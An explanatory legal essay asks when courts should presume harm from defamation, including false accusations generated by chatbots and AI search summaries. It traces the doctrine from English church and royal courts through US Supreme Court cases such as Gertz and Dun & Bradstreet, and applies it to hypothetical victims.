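# When the law should presume harm from AI failures instead of requiring proof of damage

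## What a victim must prove, and what it means to presume harm

Presumed harm is a legal rule under which a court treats a victim as harmed once the victim has proved the wrong, without evidence of the harm itself. In most civil cases, people who sue for money must show what they lost or they get nothing. The best-known exception is in defamation law, which covers false statements of fact that reach someone else and injure a person's reputation. For centuries, courts in England, and later in the United States, have let some victims of false criminal accusations recover money without showing that the accusation caused them any loss.

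The old rule has a new set of cases because chatbots and other AI systems sometimes produce false statements about real people. They may mix people up or hallucinate, which means inventing something and presenting it as fact. Haynes Boone, an American law firm, describes two of the resulting lawsuits. In 2023 a technologist, Jeffery Battle, sued Microsoft because its Bing search engine had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google places above its search results. The summary reported a nonexistent lawsuit by the state's attorney general, and Wolf River alleges that customers left after reading the summary.

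A private person may have no lost customers to show as evidence of harm. Suppose twelve people ask a chatbot about Ana, a school bookkeeper, and it falsely tells each of them that a court convicted her of embezzlement. She keeps her job and cannot name anyone who thinks less of her. She could recover a large sum, a dollar or nothing, depending on which rule a court applies, and courts and commentators often conflate the rules.

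### The steps of an ordinary claim

A claimant seeking money must prove a wrongful act, fault on the defendant's part, harm, a causal link between the act and the harm, and the amount of damages. The claimant bears the burden of proof on each point, meaning they lose if they fail to convince the court, unless a special rule shifts that burden. In a civil case, it is normally enough to show that a fact is more likely true than not.

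The wrongful act in Ana's case is defamation. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware case about AI accusations against an activist, Judge Adams (2026) listed its elements. The statement must be defamatory, refer to the claimant and reach a third party, and the third party must understand its defamatory meaning. Injury is a separate, fifth element. Reaching a third party is called publication, and one reader is enough. Ana has twelve, if she can find out about them. She should have little trouble showing that the statement is false, since the court records show no conviction, but the burden of proof on that point varies by country. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that a media defendant's statement on a matter of public concern must be provable as false before there can be liability. In England the defendant has to prove that the statement is true.

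Fault is harder to prove. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) the U.S. Supreme Court barred the states from holding a publisher or broadcaster liable without it. A private person such as Ana must usually prove negligence, a lack of reasonable care, while a public figure must prove actual malice: that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Software has no state of mind, so in Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), two lawyers at White & Case expect courts to ask whether the company was reckless in designing the model or failed to correct an error after notice. In 2025 a Georgia judge rejected the argument that a developer is negligent simply because it knows its chatbot invents things, since that would make it liable for every mistake regardless of its care. Eric Goldman's blog quotes the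 passage in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025). Ana therefore needs evidence of what a careful developer would have done, and much of it will be in the developer's files.

Even if she finds it, she still has to show harm and its cause. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Doe v. Chao* (2004), Justice Souter described the traditional view that recovery requires a wrongful act, causation, and "proof of some harm for which damages can reasonably be assessed". Ana's ordinary claim fails on proof of harm. She still has her job, and as far as she knows, nobody has shunned her. She can testify that the accusation distressed her, and American courts do count humiliation and anguish as harm, but some require more evidence than the claimant's word. In *Doe*, the Labor Department had disclosed a man's Social Security number in hearing notices, and he said that he was "torn . . .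 all to pieces". The appeals court found no evidence of physical symptoms, medical treatment, lost income or a change in his behaviour, and awarded him nothing. The Supreme Court affirmed.

### What a court may award

Compensatory damages are either special or general. Special damages repay specific losses that a claimant can itemise and prove, such as a cancelled contract. General damages cover harm that cannot be itemised, such as lost standing or distress. Nominal damages are a token sum, often a single dollar, that recognises a wrong without compensating a loss. Punitive damages punish the defendant and deter others, and a claimant must usually show something worse than carelessness to get them. A legislature may also set a fixed sum, called statutory or liquidated damages, which a victim can claim instead of proving loss.

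Any compensation Ana receives will be general damages, a term courts use in two ways. Souter's opinion in *Doe* treats general damages in defamation and privacy cases as presumed by their nature, so a court awards them without reference to any specific harm. In *NuWave Investment Corp. v. Hyman Beck & Co.* (2015), the New Jersey Supreme Court requires evidence of actual harm for general damages, just as for special damages. The two courts mean the same losses but disagree about whether the claimant must prove them.

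### Four rules that look alike

Under a rebuttable presumption of harm, the court assumes that the claimant was harmed unless the defendant shows otherwise. Ana must still prove the falsehood, the publication and the fault, but the developer then has to show that the accusation did not damage her. She can therefore win without naming anyone who thinks less of her. The developer might call the twelve users as witnesses and ask whether they believed what they read. If all twelve convincingly say no, the presumption is rebutted and she gets no compensation. A claimant's own admission can also rebut it. Haynes Boone reports that the Georgia judge found any presumption rebutted because the claimant had admitted that the output did him no harm.

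If the developer has no such evidence, Ana recovers general damages, and the jury has little to guide it on the amount. The jury in *NuWave* awarded $150,000 and $50,000 in presumed damages to two men defamed in background reports for investors, though it found in the same verdict that neither had suffered actual damage. The New Jersey courts threw the awards out, but the amounts suggest what a jury may do with little guidance.

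What such an award pays for is disputed. Lee (2012), in *Presumed Damages for Constitutional Torts*, separates two readings: presumed damages may approximate an injury that nobody proved in court, or they may put a monetary value on the violated right. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the second reading for suits over constitutional rights in *Memphis Community School District v. Stachura* (1986). A school board had suspended a teacher with pay, and a jury awarded him $275,000 in compensation after the trial judge invited it to value the "importance" of his rights. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial on compensation, reasoning that presumed damages are a substitute for ordinary compensation, possibly appropriate where an injury is likely to have happened but difficult to establish. On that account, a presumption in Ana's favour estimates harm that probably occurred. The same reasoning can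 defeat a presumption. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), which concerned school suspensions without a proper hearing, the Court declined to presume distress as courts do for the gravest defamations, because the distress was not likely enough to have occurred, nor hard enough to prove.

If a wrong is instead actionable without any proof of damage, the victim doesn't have to prove harm, and the defendant can't avoid liability by disproving it. Ana would win by showing the violation, even if all twelve users swore that they had laughed at the answer, but she would receive only nominal damages. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), Justice Thomas traced this rule to *Ashby v. White*, an English case of 1703 about a man whom officials had kept from voting. Lord Holt, dissenting, argued that "every injury imports a damage", and the House of Lords sided with him. By 1830 an English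 court had awarded nominal damages against a bank that paid a cheque one day late.

English judges sometimes put this second rule in the language of the first, which explains part of the confusion. In 1824 a court awarded a token sum for a one-day delay in making an arrest, on the ground that "the law would presume some damage", though the outcome did not depend on whether damage had occurred. New Jersey does something similar today. In *W.J.A. v. D.A.* (2012), a man had put up a website accusing his uncle of sexual abuse, an accusation that a jury had already found false. The uncle sued again and offered no evidence of loss. The trial judge wanted to know whether he had sought treatment, or whether anyone had mentioned the website to him, and dismissed the case. An appeals court revived it, and the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld that decision. It kept the doctrine of presumed damages, but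 only as a way for a claimant to reach trial and collect a nominal award. Compensation for lost reputation still requires proof. So New Jersey calls the doctrine a presumption of harm, but the award is like that for a wrong actionable without damage. Ana would get a token sum and a verdict that the accusation was false, which the court considered worth having, and in a bad enough case she would also get punitive damages.

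When a statute sets a fixed sum, its wording largely determines what a victim must prove and how much she recovers. Under a law that gives $1,000 to anyone whom an AI system falsely accuses of a crime, Ana would collect $1,000 whether or not any user believed the answer. If the law counted each of the 12 readers as a separate violation, she would collect $12,000. But a sum in a statute does not always replace proof of harm. The Privacy Act of 1974, the statute in *Doe v. Chao*, guarantees at least $1,000 to "a person entitled to recovery". The majority read those words as covering only people who had first proved some actual damages, partly because Congress had deleted general damages from the bill. A statute worded this way sets a minimum award but still requires proof of harm, so Ana would get nothing under it.

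Under the remaining rule, a court may presume that the defendant was at fault, or that the defendant's act caused a loss, but the claimant must still prove that there was a loss. The common law of defamation combined a presumption of fault with a presumption of harm. As South Carolina courts state it, once a defamation was of the kind that needed no proof of special damages, the law presumed both that the claimant had suffered general damages and that the defendant had acted with malice. A court can adopt either presumption without the other. If a court presumed only that the developer was careless, or that its chatbot caused any harm Ana suffered, she would recover nothing, because she cannot prove that she was harmed.

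This rule would be the more valuable one if the school had dismissed Ana a week after the twelve conversations without giving a reason. She could then prove exactly how much salary she had lost, but she could not prove that anyone at the school had seen the chatbot's answer. A presumption about causation could bring her a year's pay, while a presumption that her reputation suffered would not connect the dismissal to the chatbot.

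Even when the law presumes harm, a victim must still prove falsity, publication and fault. According to CALI's *Introduction to Defamation's Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)*, a casebook chapter, claimants who could rely on presumed damages still had to prove publication to a third party. If Ana typed in her own name and nobody else received the answer, she has no claim, however grave the accusation. She also has none if the developer took all reasonable care. Making AI companies pay for every false accusation would mean dropping the fault requirement, and that change needs a separate justification.

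### Which AI failures are in question

An AI failure here means an output that wrongs a particular person, whether the system made a mistake or did what a user asked. Ana's case belongs to the largest group of lawsuits so far, those over false statements about a person. Such statements do harm by changing what other people think of the person, and the victim may never learn who those people are.

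Synthetic sexual depictions are AI-made or AI-altered images or videos that show a real person nude or in a sexual act without consent. Defamation is an awkward fit because these depictions can injure the person even when viewers know they are fake. Few people would doubt that the injury is real, but the victim can seldom point to a specific financial loss.

Another difficulty arises when a program wrongly marks a bank customer as a likely fraudster, a student's essay as machine-written or a tenant as a bad risk. The person may spend an afternoon on the telephone or lose a flat without ever learning that a score existed. When such errors do a little harm to each of many people, or when several companies' systems contribute to one refusal, the harm is diffuse and few victims will find it worthwhile to sue.

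Harmful advice differs from the other failures. A user who follows a chatbot's mistaken instructions about a medicine and ends up in hospital can prove the harm with the hospital's records. The dispute will be over whether the advice caused it, since the user might have taken the same dose anyway or read the same thing elsewhere. Presuming harm would give that user almost nothing, though a presumption about causation might decide the case.

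## How libel and slander came to presume harm

For most of the past four centuries, whether Ana had to prove a loss would have depended on whether the accusation was written or spoken and, if spoken, on what it accused her of. These distinctions are left over from a long contest between English courts and have little to do with how badly an accusation hurts someone.

### Church courts and royal courts

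In medieval England, local courts heard some complaints about insults, and church courts heard those that involved a sin, such as an attack on someone's chastity. Church courts could not award damages. According to *Defamation Defined*, they usually required the offender to admit before the clergy that the insult was false and to apologise to the victim. *Rethinking Defamation* says the church courts aimed to save souls from the sin of scandal-mongering, and that defamation law began to compensate people for lost money only comparatively recently.

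The royal courts gradually found reasons to take over these cases, which Murnaghan (1972) reconstructs in *From Figment to Fiction to Philosophy*. If someone called a man a thief, the underlying question was whether he had stolen, and theft was a matter for the king's judges, so they claimed the defamation case too. They already awarded general damages for trespass, so they awarded them for defamation as well, without proof of loss.

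That argument didn't work for insults that had nothing to do with crime. Here the judges relied on a weakness of the church courts, which could make a slanderer apologise but could not make him pay for a lost sale, so the royal courts would hear a victim who had lost money. Proof of the loss gave them the power to hear his case, and this is the origin of special damages in slander. Even accusations of heresy or fornication, plainly church matters, could come before the king's judges if they had caused a worldly loss, according to *Actions on the case for defamation*, a chapter on the early cases.

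These suits became so common in the sixteenth century that judges tried to discourage them by reading insults in the mildest sense the words could have. In one reported case, a claimant lost even though the defendant had accused him of keeping men who robbed on the highway. The court reasoned that the claimant might not have known what the men did.

The special damages requirement outlasted the contest with the church, partly because it kept out petty claims. Courts also read "special damage" narrowly. A claimant whose friends had deserted him, or who was sick with worry, had not suffered it, because he had not lost money. Oddly, a claimant who proved some separate loss of money could recover for the distress as well, according to the 1938 Restatement of Torts. The Restatement is a summary of American common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors.

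### The accusations that needed no proof

Accusations of crime were exempt from the start, for the reason Murnaghan gives. Judges then exempted two other kinds of spoken accusation by analogy. One was an accusation of having a contagious disease. Seventeenth-century lawyers gave the example of plague, which kept a person's neighbours away, and the exemption recognised the loss of their company as the harm. The other was an accusation that made a person look unfit for a trade, profession or office. Early judges compared a man's calling to land he owned, so words that damaged it were like damage to property.

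Lord Sumption (2019) gives a tidier explanation in *Lachaux v Independent Print Ltd and another*, a UK Supreme Court case. He says the law treated these slanders like libel because they were especially likely to injure a reputation. That is a sensible reason to keep the list. But on Murnaghan's account, this explanation came later than the list, and it doesn't explain what the list left out.

The most obvious omission was sexual reputation. Fornication was a matter for the church, so a woman falsely called unchaste had to prove she had lost money, even though the accusation could ruin her. Maryland's legislature changed this in 1838. England did not follow until the UK Parliament's *Slander of Women Act 1891*, which removed the need to prove special damage when words imputed "unchastity or adultery to any woman or girl". To discourage petty claims, the Act prevented a woman from recovering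 more in legal costs than she had won in damages, unless the judge certified that there had been reasonable ground for suing.

The UK Parliament repealed the 1891 Act for England and Wales from 2014, and Northern Ireland did so in 2022. Parliament's 2013 reform also removed the exemption for disease, so the UK Supreme Court now counts two exempt kinds of slander in English law, down from four. American courts instead extended the sexual category to accusations against men.

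Sumption explains that where the common law presumed harm, the defendant could not rebut the presumption. Evidence that nobody believed the accusation, or that the claimant's reputation was already too bad to be made worse, could only reduce the award. Murnaghan notes that judges commonly directed juries to find for the claimant on liability, so the juries decided only the amount. They were supposed to estimate what the claimant's reputation was worth before and after the defamatory words, but nobody had a method for doing this.

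### Why writing counted as harm in itself

The law of libel came largely from the Star Chamber, a court of royal councillors and judges that punished defamation as a crime to prevent the fights and duels that insults caused. When the court awarded the victim money, it also imposed a fine. The award was closer to punishment than to compensation, so nobody needed to measure a loss. Murnaghan also reports a 1902 writer's theory that the awards were a way to repair the fortunes of dissolute noblemen, though he doubts that the writer was objective.

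Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, and the common-law courts took over its law of libel, including damages without proof of loss. That left them with two sets of rules for the same wrong, so they confined slander to speech and libel to writing, although the Star Chamber had punished both spoken and written defamation. Sumption traces libel partly to the church courts as well, so accounts of its history differ in some details.

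The judges still needed a reason for treating writing more severely than speech. In *King v Lake* (1670), as The ALI Adviser's *Why Unify Libel and Slander* recounts, Chief Baron Hale held that words "being writ and published" contained more malice than words spoken once. Greater malice is a reason to punish the writer, but it is little evidence that the victim suffered more, so later courts asserted that written words did greater and more lasting harm.

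*Thorley v Lord Kerry* (1812) settled in England that libel plaintiffs need not prove damage, though the judge disagreed with the rule. The case concerned an unsealed letter, read by a servant, that accused Lord Kerry of hypocrisy. If Thorley had spoken the same words, Kerry would have had to prove special damages, because courts presumed harm from speech only for certain accusations, such as crime or disease. Chief Justice Sir James Mansfield remarked that a rumour spoken at the Royal Exchange could travel further than a private letter, and said he would have treated writing and speech alike if the question had been new. But courts had distinguished them since the reign of Charles II, and he felt bound to follow the earlier decisions.

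Few people have defended the distinction since. Lovell (1962), in *The "Reception" of Defamation By the Common Law*, concluded that only history could explain it. According to the Institute's second Restatement (1977), "no respectable authority has ever attempted to justify the distinction on principle". Tilley (2011), in *Reviving Slander*, does find a principle, arguing that slander governed private talk within small, closed communities, where local authorities could deal with it, while libel governed public matters that passed between communities and concerned the central government. That may explain why two bodies of law developed, but it is a weaker reason to excuse the victim of a libellous letter read by only one servant from proving any loss.

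### Libel that only some readers understand

The way lawyers drafted claims led some American courts to narrow the presumption of harm in libel. When a claimant had to show special damages, the lawyer listed them after the Latin words *per quod*, meaning "whereby". When the law presumed damage, there was nothing to list, and lawyers wrote *per se* instead. Some American courts then began to use "libel per se" for writing that was defamatory on its face and "libel per quod" for writing that looked innocent until the reader knew some further fact. Because slander per quod required special damages, some courts required them for libel per quod too.

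The usual illustration is a Scottish case described in *The Twins That Were Not* (1902), a report in New Zealand's *Evening Star*. George Morrison, a hotel manager in Ullapool, married in July 1901. On 15 August the *Scotsman* printed a notice that his wife had given birth to sons four days earlier. A similar notice, announcing twin sons, appeared in October. Someone had maliciously invented the births, and the couple sued the newspaper for £1,000. It answered that it had printed the notices in good faith, with the sender's name and address on file, and that a birth announcement was not defamatory in itself. The notices could harm the couple's reputation only among readers who knew when they had married.

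The Court of Session allowed the claim. Scottish law did not separate libel from slander, so the court did not have to decide which applied, but American lawyers did. *Libel-By-Extrinsic-Fact* (Henn, 1961) cites the Morrisons' case and gives the commercial example of an innocent-looking advertisement that would damage a man if readers knew he sold kosher meat.

American lawyers disagreed about whether such victims had to prove special damages. William Prosser, author of the leading American textbook on torts, argued that most American courts required proof unless the words would have fallen into one of the four slander categories if spoken. Laurence Eldredge, a Philadelphia lawyer who had represented claimants, read the same decisions and argued that the courts presumed harm in every libel case.

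Eldredge (1972) pointed out in *Variation on Libel Per Quod* that Prosser himself had written in his 1941 textbook that presuming harm was the accepted rule in England and the great majority of American states, even for libels that depended on outside facts. Murnaghan, who mostly defended newspapers, also doubted Prosser's reading and found that the courts themselves had never expressed Prosser's four-category exception. The New Mexico Supreme Court found substantial authority on both sides.

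The quarrel mattered because Prosser was in charge of drafting the second Restatement. *Some Implications of the Constitutional Privilege To Defame* (Keeton, 1972) recounts the Institute's 1966 debate over the draft. Prosser proposed his version, and Eldredge moved to restore the 1938 text, which made a publisher of libel liable "although no special harm or loss of reputation results". John Wade offered a compromise under which the victim of a libel per quod would not need to prove special damages if the publisher knew, or should have known, the facts that made the words defamatory. Critics objected that no precedent supported this, but it passed. The wording was so hasty that, read literally, it would have excused publishers who knew the facts and held liable those who didn't. Everyone present understood what Wade meant, so they left the wording to be corrected later.

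The Institute then postponed the whole subject, because the U.S. Supreme Court had begun to impose constitutional limits on defamation law. The final text of 1977 largely sided with Eldredge. Under section 569 anyone who publishes a libel may be liable without proof of special harm, whether or not the insult shows on its face. Section 570 keeps the exempt slanders, and the sections after it define them:

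- Section 571 covers crimes that carry imprisonment or that the public regards as morally base.
- Section 572 covers loathsome diseases that can spread.
- Section 573 covers conduct or traits that would make a person unfit for a business, profession or office.

A further section covers serious sexual misconduct by either sex.

Section 621 greatly weakens section 569 by basing compensation on the harm to reputation that the claimant has proved. The Supreme Court's decisions had prompted this change. A claimant under these sections can therefore sue without showing a lost contract but still needs evidence that her reputation suffered. Wade's idea survived in the rules on fault, which make a publisher liable only if it was at least careless about whether the statement was defamatory as well as whether it was false.

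State courts don't have to follow a Restatement, and some still apply the older rules. In South Carolina, a person can sue over any written words that tend to degrade them without proving special damages, while courts in some other states still require that proof when the insult depends on facts outside the text. In *Gail Bierman and Beth Weier v. Scott Weier and Author Solutions, Inc*, a case over a self-published memoir, one judge wrote a separate opinion calling libel per se "a doctrinal relic" in the age of the internet.

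The American Law Institute's new draft merges libel and slander into a single tort and drops the special damages requirement. Lyrissa Lidsky, one of the two professors drafting it, says in The ALI Adviser's *Project Spotlight* that the old categories make no theoretical sense for a service like Snapchat. Members voted in 2026 to approve the first fourteen sections, subject to amendments, according to the Institute's *Torts: Defamation and Privacy*. Those sections cover the elements of defamation, publication, meaning and fault, but not how a court should set general damages once plaintiffs no longer have to prove a financial loss.

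### The old categories applied to AI output

All of these rules would presume harm from the chatbot's false statement that Ana was convicted of embezzlement. The twelve users read it on a screen, which makes it libel, and it is defamatory on its face. If the chatbot had spoken, the exemption for accusations of crime would have covered her, as would the one for accusations of unfitness, since she handles a school's money.

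A false claim of bankruptcy is a harder case. Suppose a chatbot tells a landlord that Ben, a nurse, went bankrupt last year. The answer is in writing, but it may not be defamatory. The English test, as Sumption states it, is whether the words tend to lower a person in the estimation of right-thinking people. Bankruptcy may not do so, because illness or divorce can bankrupt anyone.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, struggled with this in two Scottish cases about lists of debt judgments published by a company called Stubbs. Each list included a judgment that no court had made. In *Russell v Stubbs Ltd* (1913), the claimant said the entry meant he could not pay his debts, and the judges held that it could not have that meaning. In *Mazure v Stubbs Ltd* (1919), the claimant said the entry marked him as someone who refused or delayed payment and did not deserve credit. The judges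 let his case proceed, with one dissent. An invented debt is much like an invented bankruptcy, so Ben's claim might depend on how his lawyer described what readers would take the false statement to mean.

If someone says aloud that Ben went bankrupt, his occupation also matters. Bankruptcy is neither a crime nor a disease and has little to do with nursing, so he would have to prove special damages. A shopkeeper who buys stock on credit could rely on the exemption for trade, even though landlords check the finances of both nurses and shopkeepers.

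The categories also miss one kind of false answer because it isn't an insult. A chatbot that wrongly says a shop has closed down may drive away its customers, but it doesn't accuse the owner of anything. Murnaghan places such statements under a separate tort, injurious falsehood, in which the claimant must prove both that the statement was false and what loss it caused.

Now suppose that Ben's landlord asked a voice assistant and heard the answer. Spoken defamation is slander, so Ben would have to prove special damages, which he would not have to do if the answer had been written. Courts faced a similar problem with radio, the subject of an early note titled *Radio Defamation: Libel or Slander?* New York's highest court held in 1947 that a broadcaster who read defamatory remarks from a script had committed libel, and the 1977 Restatement treats all broadcast defamation as libel, with or without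 a script.

Many voice assistants generate an answer as text and then convert it to sound, so Ben could argue that the assistant was reading from a script. That argument fails for systems that produce speech directly. Ben would also struggle to call the answer a broadcast, since only one man in a kitchen heard it. In *The Death of Slander*, Garfield (2011) was already considering how text messages and speech-to-text software affected the distinction between libel and slander. It is hard to see why Ben's claim should depend on which kind of system his landlord bought, and under the Institute's new draft it would not.

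The last case raises the Morrisons' problem again. A chatbot's short biography of Martin Kelly mentions his wife and two sons. Strangers notice nothing wrong, but his parishioners know that he is a Catholic priest. The traditional English rule presumed harm here. A state that requires special damages for every libel per quod would reject Kelly's claim unless he had lost money, and his bishop may well go on paying him. Prosser's exception would let him sue without proving a loss, because the biography makes him look unfit for his office. It would have done the same for Mrs Morrison, since the birth notice implied unchastity. But it would not help a man whose biography says he was working in Spain during the year he told his friends he was nursing his dying mother. The biography implies that he lied to his friends, which fits none of the four categories.

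Under Wade's compromise, liability would depend instead on what the publisher should have known. The *Scotsman* had no practical way to check the wedding date of every couple in its birth notices. If a chatbot searches the web before it writes that Kelly has a wife, the parish website may be among its results. His lawyer would then have a much better argument that the developer should have caught the contradiction. If the chatbot wrote the biography without searching, Kelly would have to argue that it should have searched.

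## Where defamation law has withdrawn the presumption

Under the old common law, Ana could have gone to a jury with only the chatbot's false answer and one person who had read it. The U.S. Supreme Court has since limited the presumption of harm to protect free speech, and several states then dropped it altogether. England and much of Australia now make claimants prove serious harm, while Canada has kept the old rule.

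### Actual malice

The American limit began with an advertisement that the *New York Times* printed in 1960. The advertisement, an appeal for the civil rights movement, got some details wrong about how the police in Montgomery, Alabama, had treated student protesters. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner responsible for the police, sued for libel, although the advertisement did not name him. Only about 35 copies had reached Montgomery County, and none of his witnesses testified that they had believed the charges about him. The judge still told the jurors that Alabama law implied an injury from the publication itself, and they awarded Sullivan the full $500,000 he had asked for.

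In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court threw out the award. It held that the First Amendment bars a public official from recovering damages for a false statement about official conduct without proving actual malice. The term means knowing or reckless falsehood, not spite. The Court later explained that failing to investigate is not reckless in itself. The publisher must have been highly aware that the statement was probably false. The official must also prove actual malice with "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter standard than the usual one of more likely than not.

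In 1967 the Court extended the rule to public figures, in a case about a university athletic director whom a magazine had accused of fixing a football game. Neither decision abolished presumed harm, and an official who proved actual malice could still recover without evidence of loss if state law allowed it.

### The bargain in Gertz

The U.S. Supreme Court took up the presumption itself in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, represented the family of a young man killed by a policeman. *American Opinion*, a magazine of the anti-communist John Birch Society, called him a Leninist and an architect of a plot to frame the officer, and implied that he had a criminal record. Its managing editor knew nothing about Gertz beyond what he read in the article, and checked none of it. The trial judge considered the article libellous per se, so the jury decided only the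 amount of damages, which it set at $50,000. The judge then overturned the award because he concluded that anyone defamed in a discussion of a public issue must prove actual malice.

The Supreme Court disagreed with him about private people. Justice Powell reasoned that they have less chance than officials or celebrities to answer a lie in public, and have not sought attention. A state could therefore let them win by proving a lesser fault than actual malice, such as negligence. But those who proved only negligence could recover only for "actual injury". Presumed and punitive damages would require actual malice.

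Powell called the common law of defamation "an oddity of tort law" because it awarded compensation without evidence of a loss. Juries could give large sums to people who had lost nothing, and the risk of such awards would make publishers hold back true stories as well as false ones. Juries could also use the presumption to punish opinions they disliked. Powell found that a state has a strong interest in compensating an injury, but no substantial interest in awarding more.

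The Court softened the requirement of actual injury by defining the term broadly. It includes damage to a person's standing in the community, humiliation and mental anguish, and no witness has to put a dollar value on them. Two years later, in *Time, Inc. v. Firestone*, the Court held that a woman could recover for anguish even though she had withdrawn her claim for damage to her reputation. Justice White nonetheless protested in his *Gertz* dissent that the majority had made important parts of the libel law of "all or most of the 50 States" unconstitutional.

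The majority's rule on fault assumed a statement whose content would warn a careful editor that it could damage someone's reputation. The Court also declined to say what the Constitution requires when a statement looks harmless. That question matters for Martin Kelly, the priest who a chatbot falsely said had a wife and sons.

### A clerical error sent to five readers

In 1985 the Court limited *Gertz* in a case that closely resembles an automated mistake. Dun & Bradstreet sold confidential credit reports on businesses to subscribers. On 26 July 1976 it falsely told five of them that Greenmoss Builders, a Vermont construction contractor, had filed for bankruptcy. The report also grossly misstated the company's assets and debts.

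Greenmoss learned of the report by luck. Its president was discussing future financing with the company's bank that same day, and the bank told him it had received the report. He called Dun & Bradstreet, explained the mistake, and asked for a correction and the names of the other recipients so that he could assure them the company was solvent. Dun & Bradstreet promised to look into it but refused to name them. About a week later it notified the five subscribers that a former employee of Greenmoss, not the company, had filed for bankruptcy, and that Greenmoss "continued in business as usual". The president was dissatisfied with the notice and asked again for the names, but Dun & Bradstreet refused again.

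The trial showed that Dun & Bradstreet had paid a 17-year-old high school student to read Vermont's bankruptcy filings, and the student had attributed the employee's petition to the employer. The company had not checked the report with the employer, although its representative testified that it routinely checked such reports with the businesses concerned. The judge told the jurors that because the report was libellous per se, damage was "conclusively presumed", and they awarded $50,000 in compensatory or presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages.

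Dun & Bradstreet argued that *Gertz* ruled out both sums because the instructions had not required the jury to find actual malice. Vermont's highest court answered that *Gertz* protected only the news media. In *Dun & Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders, Inc.* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award on the different ground that the report did not involve a matter of public concern. Powell, writing this time for only three justices, reasoned that speech on purely private matters has less constitutional value, so the state's interest in compensating people justifies presumed and even punitive damages. The report served only the seller and a handful of customers, who had agreed not to pass it on. He added that profit would keep companies selling credit reports despite the occasional lawsuit, and that lenders have no use for false reports. Two more justices agreed with the result,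 though Justice White was also willing to overrule *Gertz*. Four dissented.

The table shows when the First Amendment allows a state to presume harm after these decisions. A state may still choose not to.

| Claimant | Topic of public concern | Purely private topic |
|---|---|---|
| Public official or public figure | Only if the claimant proves actual malice, without which the whole claim fails | Unsettled, because the Supreme Court has not decided whether actual malice is always necessary |
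| Private person | Only if the claimant proves actual malice; proof of negligence brings compensation for actual injury | Allowed without proof of actual malice |

Much therefore depends on what counts as a public concern, which judges decide from the content, form and context of the speech. Ben, the nurse whom a chatbot called bankrupt, is in nearly the same position as Greenmoss. One landlord asked about one tenant's finances, and the public had no stake in the answer. Ana's case is harder because embezzlement from a school is a crime, often against public money, so the developer would argue that the content was of public concern. Ana would reply that nobody was debating the school's accounts and that the accusation appeared only in twelve private conversations.

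Powell's other reasons fit a chatbot less well. Dun & Bradstreet's customers had promised to keep the report confidential, but Ben's landlord can repeat what he reads to anyone. A lender who catches a credit agency in a few mistakes will also take its business elsewhere, so the agency has a strong reason to be accurate. Ben's landlord may never discover the mistake, and if he pays for the chatbot at all, it is probably for reasons unrelated to Ben. When customers put less pressure on a developer to be careful, the law has to do more.

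### States that gave up the presumption

According to the Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, most states still presume damages for statements in certain especially harmful categories. Several do not, and Tennessee's reasons show how *Gertz* influenced state law beyond what the ruling required.

In June 1971 the *Memphis Press-Scimitar* reported that a woman had gone to Ruth Nichols's home, found her husband there with Mrs. Nichols, and shot at them both, wounding Mrs. Nichols in the arm. The report implied an affair and left out that Mr. Nichols and two neighbours had been in the living room with them. Mrs. Nichols testified that friends turned against her and that the family had to move. She changed her telephone number four times to escape callers who told her she had finally been caught. The trial judge nevertheless ended the case in the newspaper's favour, partly because she had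 proved no special damages.

In *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols* (1978), the Tennessee Supreme Court gave Mrs. Nichols a new trial and abolished the distinction between libel per se and libel per quod. It reasoned that the distinction had mattered only because it determined when a court would presume damage, and that *Gertz* no longer let courts presume it. Every claimant would now have to prove injury, whether or not the insult was obvious. This helped people like Mrs. Nichols or the Morrisons, whose case the court cited, because they no longer had to show that an indirect insult had cost them money. But people openly accused of a crime lost the presumption of damage.

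The *Nichols* court read *Gertz* too broadly. *Gertz* barred presumed damages only for claimants who could not prove actual malice, and seven years after *Nichols*, *Greenmoss* lifted even that bar for statements on private topics. Tennessee has not restored the presumption, and *Nichols* was still the leading authority when Adams applied the state's law in July 2026, in the activist Robby Starbuck's case against Google.

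Kansas courts also stopped presuming damage from libel after *Gertz*, and the Kansas Supreme Court kept to that view in *Marcus v. Swanson* (2023), long after *Greenmoss*. Elysia Marcus, a dissatisfied patient, had posted two Yelp reviews of a cosmetic surgeon, Eric Swanson. Both sides agreed that the reviews were false and defamatory. A jury awarded Swanson $15,000, but the trial judge set the award aside because Swanson had not proved any damage to his reputation.

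Swanson's evidence of harm was that his practice's rating had dropped from 5 stars to 3.5 and that a former patient, Nicole Neufeld, had worried that the review would put others off. The Kansas Supreme Court found neither sufficient. A one-star rating is an opinion, so the drop in the average did not come from the false statements in the text. Neufeld had gone back to Swanson after reading the review, and his revenue, profit and number of patients had risen in the following year. The judges acknowledged that he would have trouble finding patients who had read the review and stayed away, since he would never have met them, but they still required a fact from which to infer harm. They contrasted him with a heart surgeon in an earlier case whose evidence was thin but sufficient. The surgeon had received fewer job approaches and invitations to write after colleagues criticised him.

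In Kansas, a claimant who cannot prove damage to reputation cannot recover for distress or any other harm. In Tennessee, humiliation or anguish is enough. Angela Plese wrote on Facebook that her neighbour Linda Austin's criminal record in Texas involved a gun, but Austin had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over an accident while driving under the influence. The trial judge awarded Austin more than $100,000 in all. An appeals court struck out $20,000 for loss of reputation because it found no evidence of any, but let her keep most of the rest, including damages for distress. Ana would therefore probably lose in Kansas, but in Tennessee she could ask a jury to compensate her for her distress.

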